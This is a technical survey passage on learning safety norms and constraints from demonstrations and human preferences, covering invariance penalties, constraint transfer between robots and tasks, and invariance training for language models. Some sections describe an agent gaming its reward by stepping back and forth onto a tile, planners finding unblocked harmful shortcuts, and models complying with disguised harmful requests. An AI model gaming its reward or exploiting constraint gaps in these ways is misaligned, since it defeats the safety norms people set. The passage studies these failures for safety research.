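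Their method adds the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to inverse reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the penalty for each expert e is:

‖average features in e's demonstrations − average features the model predicts‖²

Suppose three experts all score 10 for progress towards the goal, but one passes the window 6 times per run and the other two never do. If the model predicts 10 for progress and 2 for the window, progress adds nothing to the penalty, while the squared errors for the window add 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. The network that computes the features can lower the penalty by shrinking the window feature.

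The first experiment used a grid where three groups took different routes to the same corner and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. Pooling all the demonstrations produced a reward that overfitted the recorded paths. With the penalty, the reward accounted for all three routes.

They then learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, changed the robots' body mass, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table gives the true reward these policies earned when AIRL was the underlying method. The smoothness penalty is a standard alternative that discourages sharp changes in the learned reward.

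| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty worked better than no penalty on every robot, but on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah the smoothness penalty achieved most or all of the same gain. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they say that finding it automatically remains the main obstacle to using the method. They created their varied "experts" by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies, so the experts were less varied than the term suggests.

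The larger problem for safety norms is that the method's penalty keeps whatever people share, whether that is a goal or a norm. Its experts share a goal but reach it in different ways, so the invariant part of their reward is the goal. The kitchen users pursue different goals under a shared norm. Like IRM, the method also needs many suitably different environments.

### Shared, but not about safety

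GRID's general reward on the motorway rises when a car accelerates. This is correct, because all three drivers were rewarded for speed, and the weight on speed (1.0) was larger than the weight on a collision (−0.5), although a collision also cuts short future rewards. But a developer who used this reward for a new task, such as crossing a school car park, would carry over the preference for speed along with the aversion to collisions. More data from the same drivers would not separate the two.

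Users can also share a preference for a cue that merely accompanies good work. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined how people rated chatbot replies and found that, of the features studied, length had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, while refusals or disclaimers went with 2.14 fewer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence from several methods of collecting preferences that annotators tend to pick longer replies and reward flattery. If everyone favours length to the same degree, length passes any test of invariance across users.

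The weight on length might still fail a test across requests. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length counted for more on controversial topics and after long prompts, and participants shared this pattern. A developer who treated each kind of request as an environment could notice that the weight on length was unstable, even though users agreed about it.

Users can share preferences that work against safety. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied votes on LMArena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' replies. After adjusting for length, refusing the user's request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the votes often favoured toxic content. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, annotators chose replies that went along with violent or illegal requests 14 percentage points less often.

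*EvalTree* (2025) looked at pairs of replies from the same site in which a moderation tool had flagged exactly one as toxic. The toxic reply won 51% of the time, tied 21% and lost 28%. Many of the losing replies were refusals, so voters may have wanted an answer more than they wanted toxicity. Either way, a reward model trained on the votes would learn to favour the toxic replies. Praise in ordinary chats has a similar problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users tend to praise a model for not refusing improper requests, many of which were attempts to get round its safeguards.

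People with different goals may also want the same means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed how badly a learner can do when it mistakes a means for an end. In a household version of their example, a dinner party is worth 100 points, and an occasion for one comes up once every 100 days on average. Each party requires a day of shopping, which subtracts 1 point. Each cycle takes about 102 days and earns a net 99 points, or 0.97 a day.

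Suppose the learned reward gives each shopping day 5 points because the user likes shopping days for the parties they lead to. The cycle then earns 105 points in 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while shopping every day and putting off the party earns 5 a day. The robot therefore shops forever, and the user loses a point a day, which is the worst possible outcome.

Preference learning can produce this mistake on its own. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and consider where each step leads, a standard reward model fitted to unlimited data learns the long-run value of each state instead of its immediate reward. If people compare longer clips, the model learns a mixture of the two.

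They model one person, but learning from many users could make the problem worse. Money, electricity and a clear worktop all help with serving food, clearing the table and sweeping the floor. A method that separates the rewards users share from those specific to each user would tend to class these means as shared and the purposes they serve as specific to each user. The robot would then carry a reward for acquiring resources into every new task.

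### About safety, but not shared

A norm can also be missing from the shared part because only some users had occasion to show it. Suppose only one user, who wants food served, has the robot handle hot oil. Then only that user's data contain a penalty for spilling it. The learner can't distinguish a general rule from a personal dislike, because both fit the data.

Taken alone, GRID's emphasis loss favours putting a safety penalty in the specific reward, when it belongs in the general one. Suppose spilling oil has a total reward of −1. The loss is −0.27 if the general reward carries the whole penalty and −0.73, which is better, if the specific reward does. The specific network's small size pushes the penalty towards the general reward, and adding a constant to the general reward may do the same. The lava penalty did end up in the general reward, but all three agents had that penalty. Chang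 and colleagues warn that GRID may not separate the two rewards reliably unless the demonstrators' data cover enough states and actions.

Other protections are for people who never use the system. The three kitchen users may not mind a robot that sweeps at midnight, even if the neighbour downstairs does. No user's reward includes the neighbour's objection, so the shared part can't include it either, however much data the users supply. On the simulated motorway, the demonstrators avoided other cars because a collision lost them points, but their rewards didn't penalise cutting in and forcing another driver to brake. The learned reward therefore protects other drivers only from harms that also hurt the car causing them.

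These omissions differ from the cultural disagreements described earlier, in which people had considered an act and judged it differently. A user who has never handled hot oil might accept the rule as soon as someone asked about it.

### Possible repairs

More varied users, or the same users doing more varied jobs, help rule out cues that accompany only some people's work. The kind of variety mattered in experiments by Glazer and colleagues, where the hidden shared rule was that a robot arm should move at a set speed. When they trained on one task with five different target positions, new agents reached 82% to 93% of that speed at new positions, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. When they trained on six tasks, the learned and true rewards had a correlation of 0.88 on an unseen task. An agent trained on the learned reward averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32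 for an agent without the learned reward.

Adding more varied users can't remove a cue or habit that all of them share. If the learner keeps only what every user shows, adding users can also make it drop more norms, because each new user may have had no occasion to show a norm that the others did.

Explicit safety labels address the problem more directly. Drivers will reward speed if asked which of two runs they prefer, but may not if asked whether anything dangerous happened. Lin and Brown's safety-only comparisons worked almost as well as access to the true penalty, though they came from simulated users. People who aren't users, such as the neighbour or a pedestrian, can also provide labels, but they would still disagree with one another as human raters do.

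Negative examples, which record a broken rule and the resulting penalty, can supply norms that competent users never reveal. Chang and colleagues had a source of them in the lava experiment, where a quarter of the 2,000 trajectories came from agents that had completed only one round of training and were still exploring broadly. They recommend mixing exploratory and skilled behaviour, but did not report what happens without the exploratory part. Spilling hot oil on purpose to teach a robot would be unsafe, so a developer would need a simulator or records of real accidents.

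A person can also inspect what the learner extracted before anyone uses it. Movva and colleagues use software to find recurring differences between paired replies, and a language model to describe each difference in words. This is how they found the dislike of refusals on LMArena. After they relabelled the harmful examples, the safety score of a reward model trained on the data rose by 37%, with no loss of general performance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly condenses preference data into written principles that people can check for bias. But such descriptions are incomplete. Movva and colleagues' features captured about two-thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond chance, and the remaining third could include a bad habit.

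Reviewers may also approve of a corrected description that is no more accurate than the original. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had people make 20 choices and told some of them in plain language what a model had inferred about their preferences. Letting people confirm or delete these inferences raised the model's accuracy on new choices by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas. It made no reliable difference for films, yet people still preferred the summaries based on their corrections. Participants were reviewing their own preferences, which should be easier than reviewing a safety rule on behalf of many people.

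Finding a bad cue is easier than removing it. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model still favoured wordy answers to school mathematics questions, while some of the newest overcorrected and penalised them.

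A reviewer can add missing norms as well as delete bad ones. For example, they could forbid noisy work at night for the neighbour's sake, but only if they remember to consider the neighbour.

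## When does a learned constraint survive a new goal or a new environment?

A learned constraint can fail after training because the goal changes, because the robot's body or surroundings change, or because a more capable planner searches harder for high scores under the same constraint. For the kitchen robot, these changes could be a new job, a weaker arm and a software upgrade. In simulated tests, simple limits on position have transferred well from one robot to another, but constraints learned on one task have often been too lax or too strict on another.

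### The learner finds the point of no return

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that a constraint learned from demonstrations depends on the demonstrator's dynamics. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) approximates the backward reachable tube. The tube includes the failure set, which contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. It also includes every state from which the driver can't prevent the harm, such as a car one metre from the tree at full speed.

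A driver who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, because entering it leads to a crash. Someone who avoids only trees would therefore drive the same way as someone who avoids the whole tube, whatever their destination, so we can't tell from demonstrations which rule a driver is following.

The learner then compares how often the robot and the expert visit each state:

score(s) = log[ share of the robot's time in s / share of the expert's time in s ]

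The proof assumes that the robot and the expert both choose their actions with some randomness. A robot practising without a constraint then visits every state occasionally, while the expert visits every state outside the tube but never enters it. If the robot spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If the expert never visits a state, the score is infinite, so the states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube.

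No real expert visits every safe state, so the learner still needs demonstrations of varied tasks to avoid forbidding safe ones. The tube also allows for the worst possible gust of wind or patch of ice, so a lucky driver could pass through its edge unharmed, a case the proof does not cover.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the clumsy car by up to 0.7. For each car, Kim and colleagues' algorithm learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. A separate solver computed the true tubes from the cars' dynamics. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the clumsy car's constraint was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to areas the experts rarely visited.

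For the agile car, the tube was close to the failure set. Most earlier studies used agile robots, and Qadri and colleagues say this gave the impression that ICL recovers the failure set itself.

### Two cars and one distance rule

A car's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is how sharply it can brake. At 20 m/s, a car with good brakes (8 m/s²) needs 25 metres to stop, and a car with weak brakes (2 m/s²) needs 100 metres. Suppose a learner watches only drivers with good brakes. They never come closer to a wall than v²/16, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s, so the learner forbids any shorter distance.

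This rule is unsafe for the car with weak brakes if the car checks only whether its present state breaks the rule. It will drive at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall, brake as hard as it can, and hit the wall at 17 m/s. In the kitchen, a limit on how fast the robot may turn with a stack of plates likewise depends on how firmly it can hold them.

The car would be safe if it planned all the way to a stop, using a correct model of its own brakes. It would then start braking 100 metres from the wall, because braking any later would break the rule. But the car needs 10 seconds to stop, and if it planned only 3 seconds ahead, it would hold 20 m/s until 85 metres from the wall, which is too late.

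Qadri and colleagues make a similar point about transfer from a very agile robot to a less agile one. They also say that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a clumsier one too cautious. The two cars are a counterexample, because planning under the borrowed rule gives exactly the 100 metres that the weak brakes need. Nor does the constraint make the clumsier robot too cautious in any other case where the more agile robot can do everything the clumsier one can. The more agile robot could then follow any path that keeps the clumsier one safe, so its constraint doesn't forbid that path.

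Transfer in the opposite direction causes excessive caution. A rule learned from drivers with weak brakes limits the car with good brakes to 10 m/s at 25 metres from a wall, even though it could stop in time from 20 m/s. In a tighter space, such a rule might leave a robot with no permitted route.

### Learning from two sets of dynamics

A developer can also express a norm as a penalty within a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a reward learned under some dynamics still works under others. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Give every state s any number Φ(s), and add this to the reward:

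Φ(s) − γ·(average Φ of the next state)

Here γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for the value at the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. But the average depends on the dynamics, so if they change, the additions may no longer cancel, and the learned reward may favour behaviour the expert never wanted.

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics rules out many of these additions, because the learned reward must explain both experts. Earlier researchers had a yes-or-no test, called the rank condition, for whether two sets of dynamics rule out every addition except a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that exact transfer to a wide range of dynamics requires ruling out all other additions.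 However, the test assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies.

With finite demonstrations, a pair of experts can pass the rank condition and still be almost useless for recovering the reward. In an example with two states, the true reward is 1 in state B and 0 in state A. Expert 1 lands in A 75% of the time, whatever it does. Expert 2 lands in A 25% of the time, or slightly more often if it takes one particular action in A. The experts have almost no control over which state they reach, so their actions reveal almost nothing about the reward. The pair passes the rank condition, yet a reward with the opposite sign explains expert 1's behavior perfectly and expert 2's almost perfectly. If new dynamics let an agent stay in B, an agent trained on the reversed reward will keep leaving it.

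Restricting the learner to rewards that depend only on the state, as some researchers do, wouldn't help here, because the true reward and the reversed one both meet that restriction.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how different the two sets of dynamics are. (It is the second "principal angle" between them, since the first is always zero.) Suppose each expert falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward by at most ε̂. Under any other dynamics, the loss from using the learned reward is then at most:

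ε = ε̂ / [η·σ·sin²(θ/2)]

The constants η and σ depend on the problem. The sine term multiplies the error by 4 at an angle of 60° and by 365 at 6°. Two experts are therefore enough for transfer to any dynamics if their own dynamics differ sufficiently and the learned reward explains both experts well.

With one expert, the bound is:

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D²·sin²(θ_max) }

Here D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards, and θ_max is the largest angle between the expert's dynamics and the new ones. Even if ε̂ is zero, the bound grows as the new dynamics become less like the expert's, so learning from one expert guarantees transfer only to similar dynamics.

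These guarantees are far too loose to use as numerical safety margins. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and the most common model of a randomly varying expert, with its randomness set to 1, two factors in the two-expert bound multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. The bound covers the worst case, and real transfer may be much better. In a grid world where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid in which the actions had swapped meanings.

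The two experts must also share the whole reward, but users with different goals have different rewards. A developer could meet this condition by having one user do the same job with two different robots, but would still have to separate the safety penalty from the user's goal.

### Moving constraints between robots

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) transferred a constraint from one simulated robot to two others. They used 45 demonstrations by a four-legged "ant" to learn the constraint that it must not cross the line x = −3. They then applied this constraint to the same ant with two of its legs disabled, and to a simple robot called Point, whose goal was to circle the starting area at a distance of 10 units. Both new robots reached expert-level reward, averaged over five repetitions. Constraints learned by two simpler methods also prevented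 violations, but they forbade so much that the robots got less reward than a robot trained with no constraint.

This was an easy test, because a line on the ground is in the same place for every robot. For Point, the researchers also had to relearn the constraint from the ant's position alone, since the ant's other measurements don't apply to Point. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) notes that researchers had mainly used such methods to find straight limits on a single measurement, and reports that the methods did relatively poorly on more complicated boundaries.

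*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) provides a harder test. Its method takes measurements from demonstrations (the robot's speed, its acceleration and 16 readings of how close hazards are), draws boxes around them and forbids everything outside the boxes. The researchers trained two robots, Point and Car, on two tasks, reaching a goal (Goal) and pushing a box to a goal (Push), then tried every constraint on every combination of robot and task. Each cell gives the reward followed by the true safety cost, averaged over ten trials.

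| Constraint learned from | Used on Point, Goal | Used on Point, Push | Used on Car, Goal | Used on Car, Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 | 4.9 / 35.1 | 0.7 / 47.4 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 0.4 / 18.7 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 | 15.1 / 33.7 | 0.7 / 48.7 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 24.6 |

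The learned constraints transferred less well to a new task than to a new robot. Constraints learned on the Goal task were too lax for the Push task and roughly doubled the safety cost. Those learned on Push were too strict for Goal, where they kept the safety cost low but the robots earned almost no reward.

Changing only the robot gave mixed results. On Push, the results hardly changed, though even the experts did badly there. On Goal, Point earned nearly its usual reward under Car's constraint, but its cost rose by 47%. Point's constraint cut Car's reward by two-thirds. One likely reason is that the boxes also limit speed and acceleration, which depend on the robot's body.

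The method also lacks the guarantee of CoCoRL, whose safe set is the convex hull of demonstrated behaviour. Baert and colleagues say that a union of boxes is convex, but this is not true in general, since the union of two separate boxes leaves out the points between them.

Jang and colleagues changed the object a robot carried. Their method, transferable constraint learning, learned from 32 simulated demonstrations of carrying a bar on a tray. The hidden rule was that the object must not tilt more than 15°. With two new objects, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials, as much as 72 percentage points ahead of the next best method. Three other constraint learners had performed similarly to one another with the original starts and goals, but their success rates fell sharply with the new objects. Jang and colleagues infer that the constraints these three learned still contained parts of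 the old task.

A real robot arm trained with their method on demonstrations with a bar then carried a T-shaped object. Cho and colleagues also used a real arm to test whether their logical rules for inserting a peg transferred when they changed the slope of the hole to −25°, 60° and 90°. They present that test as a qualitative demonstration, so it doesn't show how often transfer fails.

### Where no demonstrator went

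If only the goal changes, the failure set and the tube stay the same, so a perfectly learned constraint would remain correct. But with a new reward, the robot can reach states that no demonstrator visited, where the learned constraint is a guess.

Peng and Billard's method makes this guess explicit. In practice runs that earned more reward than a demonstration, it labels a state as forbidden if the state's average distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it forbids almost every state that the demonstrators didn't visit.

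Suppose the back of the plate cupboard and a hot pan are both 40 cm from anywhere the demonstrators reached. A threshold of 30 cm could forbid both, and a threshold of 50 cm would permit both. We can't tell from the demonstrations which threshold is right. Peng and Billard tested their learned constraints with shifted starting points and goals, but a new job could take the robot much further from the data.

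The old reward also determines where the learner looks for violations. Baert and colleagues delete rules that the robot seldom breaks, reasoning that they cover areas with little reward. That makes sense for the old task, but the new task may offer its largest rewards in those areas. For example, a robot learning to serve food has no reason to touch the shelf of plates, so the learner might delete a rule about the shelf. But a robot putting the shopping away would benefit from clearing that shelf.

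*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fills some of the gaps with simulated behaviour. The method learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, then slightly changes the expert's actions inside the model. If a changed version would earn more reward, the learner treats it as a likely violation. This reasoning is valid if the expert did as well as the rules allowed and the model is accurate.

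In four simulated mazes, the new method mapped the forbidden region much more accurately than an earlier method, which also needed recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. The overlap score, which is the area shared by the learned and true regions divided by the area that either one covers, averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for the earlier one.

Robots planning with the new, better maps still broke the true constraint in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Even with the true map, the same planner clipped some corners and broke the constraint in up to 6% of steps. But in the maze with a round obstacle, it broke the constraint in 8% of steps with the learned map and in none with the true map, so errors in the learned map explain that difference.

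Zhang, Chou and Chiu acknowledge that the imagined behaviour is only as good as the model's predictions outside the demonstrations. It also consists of small changes that increase the old reward, so it may miss behaviour that a new task would reward.

### A better planner finds the gaps

A constraint with few errors can still fail often if the planner examines many plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a harmful shortcut that the constraint wrongly permits, and every such shortcut scores higher than any safe plan. A planner that examines 10 random plans and picks the best has a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%.

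Harmful shortcuts will probably score well, because a safety rule affects a planner only where breaking the rule would raise the planner's score. ICL relies on this when it compares the robot's score with the expert's. On a new task there may be no expert score, and a very high score could reflect either a harmful shortcut or a harmless improvement.

In a small example, Anwar and colleagues rewarded an agent for moving onto golden tiles, intending it to travel clockwise around a track. The agent earned more by stepping back and forth onto one tile. From a single demonstration, the learner found a constraint that stopped this. But the agent could move only clockwise or anticlockwise, so once it couldn't go back, it had no other way to exploit the reward, whereas a kitchen robot would have many.

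When a rule blocks one trick, AI safety researchers call the next available one the "nearest unblocked strategy". This problem underlies Rohin Shah's caveat about fixed lists of norms. When a reader asked Shah how pessimistic he was about it, he said it was too early to tell. He thought such strategies were very likely if the norms were never updated. He said the approach might work if the norms kept evolving, but they would have to change as fast as the world did.

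The constraints in these experiments stay fixed once training ends. Updating them would help only if someone recognised each new workaround as harmful before it did serious damage, and a faster planner leaves less time for that.

### Assessing the defences

One defence is to keep the robot close to demonstrated behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe CoCoRL as treating any unseen behaviour as unsafe, and Lin and Brown's skill method discourages unfamiliar skills. Papadopoulos and Vouros want their robot to improve in familiar states and stay conservative in unfamiliar ones. They test this on four simulated tasks, from staying inside a boundary to pushing objects among hazards.

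Staying close to the data gives a strong optimiser fewer errors to exploit, but it reduces performance on new jobs. It also doesn't protect against new dynamics. If the car with weak brakes copies drivers with good brakes exactly, it will start braking where they do and take longer to stop.

Uncertainty estimates let a developer choose how cautious to be. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposed estimating a range of possible constraints, because a single best guess may be inaccurate. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method mentioned earlier, in which the developer sets the confidence level.

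In their example, eight comparable demonstrations support a plan and none count against it. Their formula then gives 90% confidence that at least 77% of people would judge the plan safe. With only two demonstrations, that minimum share falls to 46%, so the robot is more cautious when it has less evidence.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two driving tasks based on recordings of human drivers. For four of the five robots, fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint at 70% confidence. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, the share was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose as demonstrations were added. Raising the confidence level reduced both violations and reward.

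These tests used the demonstrated tasks, so they don't show whether the confidence levels hold for new goals. Strong optimisation could also make the levels misleading. If the constraint wrongly allows one plan in five and the planner tends to select those plans, its chosen plan could be unsafe far more than 20% of the time.

For new dynamics, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the robot's body. The new robot must also be able to match the expert's behaviour on those features. For the cars, a suitable feature would be spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus the car's own stopping distance. If drivers with good brakes never let it fall below zero, a car with weak brakes following the same rule would stay at least 100 metres away at 20 m/s. The rule works even if the car checks only its present state. But the developer has to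 know each car's stopping distance and realise beforehand that braking matters.

Qadri and colleagues also propose, as future work, learning a separate constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This should bring the result closer to the failure set. For cars that brake at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the forbidden distances at 20 m/s are 100, 50 and 25 metres, so only the last 25 metres would stay forbidden. If one constraint wrongly permits a state, however, the combined rule would permit it too, even if all the others correctly forbid it. Each robot would also have to plan its whole path under the combined rule, because the smaller forbidden set can leave out states from which that robot can no longer avoid a crash.

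## Does the approach work for language models?

Invariance training can make a language model's safety behaviour more consistent across different wordings of a request. There is much less evidence that it can extract a norm from users who want different things. Lin and Brown's toy task with replies about pets had users as environments, but the main methods for language models use something else:

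- Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, split the training data into easy and difficult groups and push the model to do equally well on both.
- Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, make a reward model's features look the same in two domains, such as English and Korean.
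- Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, push a model to do equally well on different wordings and formats of the same request.

None of the three would reveal that users disagree about a norm, because each takes its judgements from one pooled source.

### Easy and difficult prompts

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Zheng and colleagues wanted to prevent this second stage from raising scores in easy ways without improving replies to difficult prompts.

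Their data had no group labels, so they trained a classifier to sort the replies into two groups, making the gap between the groups' average returns as large as possible. The language model then maximises:

average return − β · variance of the groups' average returns

The second term is the V-REx penalty, applied to returns instead of errors. Training alternates between the classifier and the language model, so the classifier keeps searching for the split that most violates the invariance.

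Zheng and colleagues also adjusted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They multiplied it by the probability that a reply belongs to the better-performing group, which lets the model change more on prompts that are difficult for it.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. On harmful prompts, human judges preferred the method's replies in 39% of cases and those from standard training with a drift penalty in 26%. The margin was smaller, 31% to 27%, against direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. When the researchers removed the variance term, GPT-4 judged the method about equal to standard training, so that term produced most of the gain.

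The tests on new data used harmful prompts from a different dataset and, for summarisation, news articles instead of the Reddit posts used in training. The method's share of wins mostly rose. On news articles, it lost to training without a drift penalty in 13% of cases, compared with 32% on Reddit posts.

The groups reflect the model's performance rather than who is asking. The variance term can also reward the model for getting worse on the easy group, as V-REx can when applied to errors.

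### Features that hide the domain

Wu and Choudhury start with labelled comparisons in one domain, the source, and unlabelled text in another, the target. Their method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), adds two small networks to a language model:

- The critic learns to tell source text from target text using the language model's features. The language model learns to make this impossible, by reducing the distance between the two sets of features.
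- The reward head learns to predict people's choices in the source domain, using the Bradley–Terry model.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into the other. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and with one trained on target labels, which DIAL does not use. The figures are averages over the test sets in each setting. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the correlation between the model's ranking of essays and the human ranking.

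| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to a full safety dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Short fragments of argument to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as using target labels across languages, but it closed only about a seventh of the gap for essays, where the two domains differed most. Only the third row concerns safety, and its ten examples came from the same dataset as the test. That result shows that DIAL can improve results when few labels are available, but it doesn't show that DIAL can carry a safety norm to a new kind of task.

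Wu and Choudhury prove an upper bound on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · distance between the domains

Here K limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to another. The distance in the theorem is between the texts themselves, which training can't change. Training instead brings the features together, and matched features can still be associated with the wrong preferences.

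Wu and Choudhury describe such a case, in which the model has to pick out the one vegetable among several fruits in the source task and the one fruit among several vegetables in the target task. The rule "not fruit" is always right in the first task and always wrong in the second, and DIAL could learn it while matching the features. They recommend more varied target data. In their test with five kinds of food, DIAL learned to pick the odd one out in new categories, while the model trained only on source labels often did no better than chance.

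DIAL also differs from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires people to judge a given feature the same way in every environment. DIAL instead requires the features to be equally common in both environments. Suppose a plate breaks in 10% of clips from the kitchen and 40% of clips from a workshop. A feature that records breakages then helps predict where a clip came from, so DIAL's domain loss discourages it, even though everyone agrees that breakages are bad.

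### Reliable questions as anchors

Wang and colleagues enforce invariance across wordings. A model may refuse a plainly harmful request but comply when someone disguises it. Training on both versions is difficult because some answers are much easier to score than others. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, but an open-ended reply needs a judge, usually another language model, whose mistakes the trained model can learn to exploit.

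Call the multiple-choice version the anchor. Let R_a be the model's risk on the anchor and R_o its risk on the open version, where lower is better. V-REx adds the variance of the two risks to their average. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the objective is:

L = ½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)·(R_a − R_o)²

Write G for the gap R_o − R_a, which is positive when the model does better on the anchor. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Differentiating L and collecting terms gives:

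∇L = ½(1 − λG)·∇R_a + ½(1 + λG)·∇R_o

If λG is greater than 1, the number in front of ∇R_a is negative, so this part of the update raises the anchor's risk.

For example, suppose the risk is 0.1 on the anchor and 0.6 on the open version, and λ is 4. The objective is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If the model gets worse on the anchor, so that its risk there rises to 0.35, and the risk on the open version stays at 0.6, the objective falls to about 0.54. Wang and colleagues prove that such harmful steps exist whenever λG exceeds 1 and the model can get worse on the anchor without changing on the open version.

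Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularisation (AIR), treats the anchor's risk as a constant inside the penalty:

L = ½(R_a + R_o) + λ·(R_o − [R_a, held fixed])²

∇L = ½·∇R_a + (½ + 2λG)·∇R_o

The coefficient of ∇R_a is now always ½, so the penalty never pushes the model to do worse on the anchor. The anchor's risk can still change, because the same network answers both versions.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics problems, grouped so that each group contained several versions of one item. They used fixed rules to score the anchors, which included multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A frozen copy of the model judged open replies about safety and morality, and GPT-4.1 scored the open replies in the final evaluation. The base training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several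 replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

The table gives group accuracy, the percentage of groups in which the model answered every version correctly. For the "new" columns, the researchers generated the test prompts with different models and procedures.

| Training | Safety, familiar | Safety, new | Morality, familiar | Morality, new | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new |
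|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2 | 13.7 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 64.6 | 40.7 |
| GRPO + V-REx | 35.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| GRPO + AIR | 84.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |

In the paper's headline results, which are averages over the three subjects, group accuracy rose by 12.71 percentage points over GRPO on familiar kinds of prompt (from 56.69% to 69.40%) and by 33.49 points on new kinds (from 23.05% to 56.54%). With a different base method, GSPO, the gain on new kinds of prompt was 24.55 points.

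V-REx did the most harm in safety and morality, where anchors were much more reliable than open judgements. It did little harm in mathematics, where rules could check most answers. This fits the explanation that a symmetric penalty worsens performance on reliable cases.

Group accuracy counts a group as correct only if the model gets every version right. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the new safety prompts correctly, but its group accuracy was only 26%. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one wording that works, so group accuracy is often the more relevant measure.

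The new prompts tested AIR on new ways of asking within the same three subjects, so they did not test whether a norm learned in one subject carried over to another.

### When the anchor is wrong

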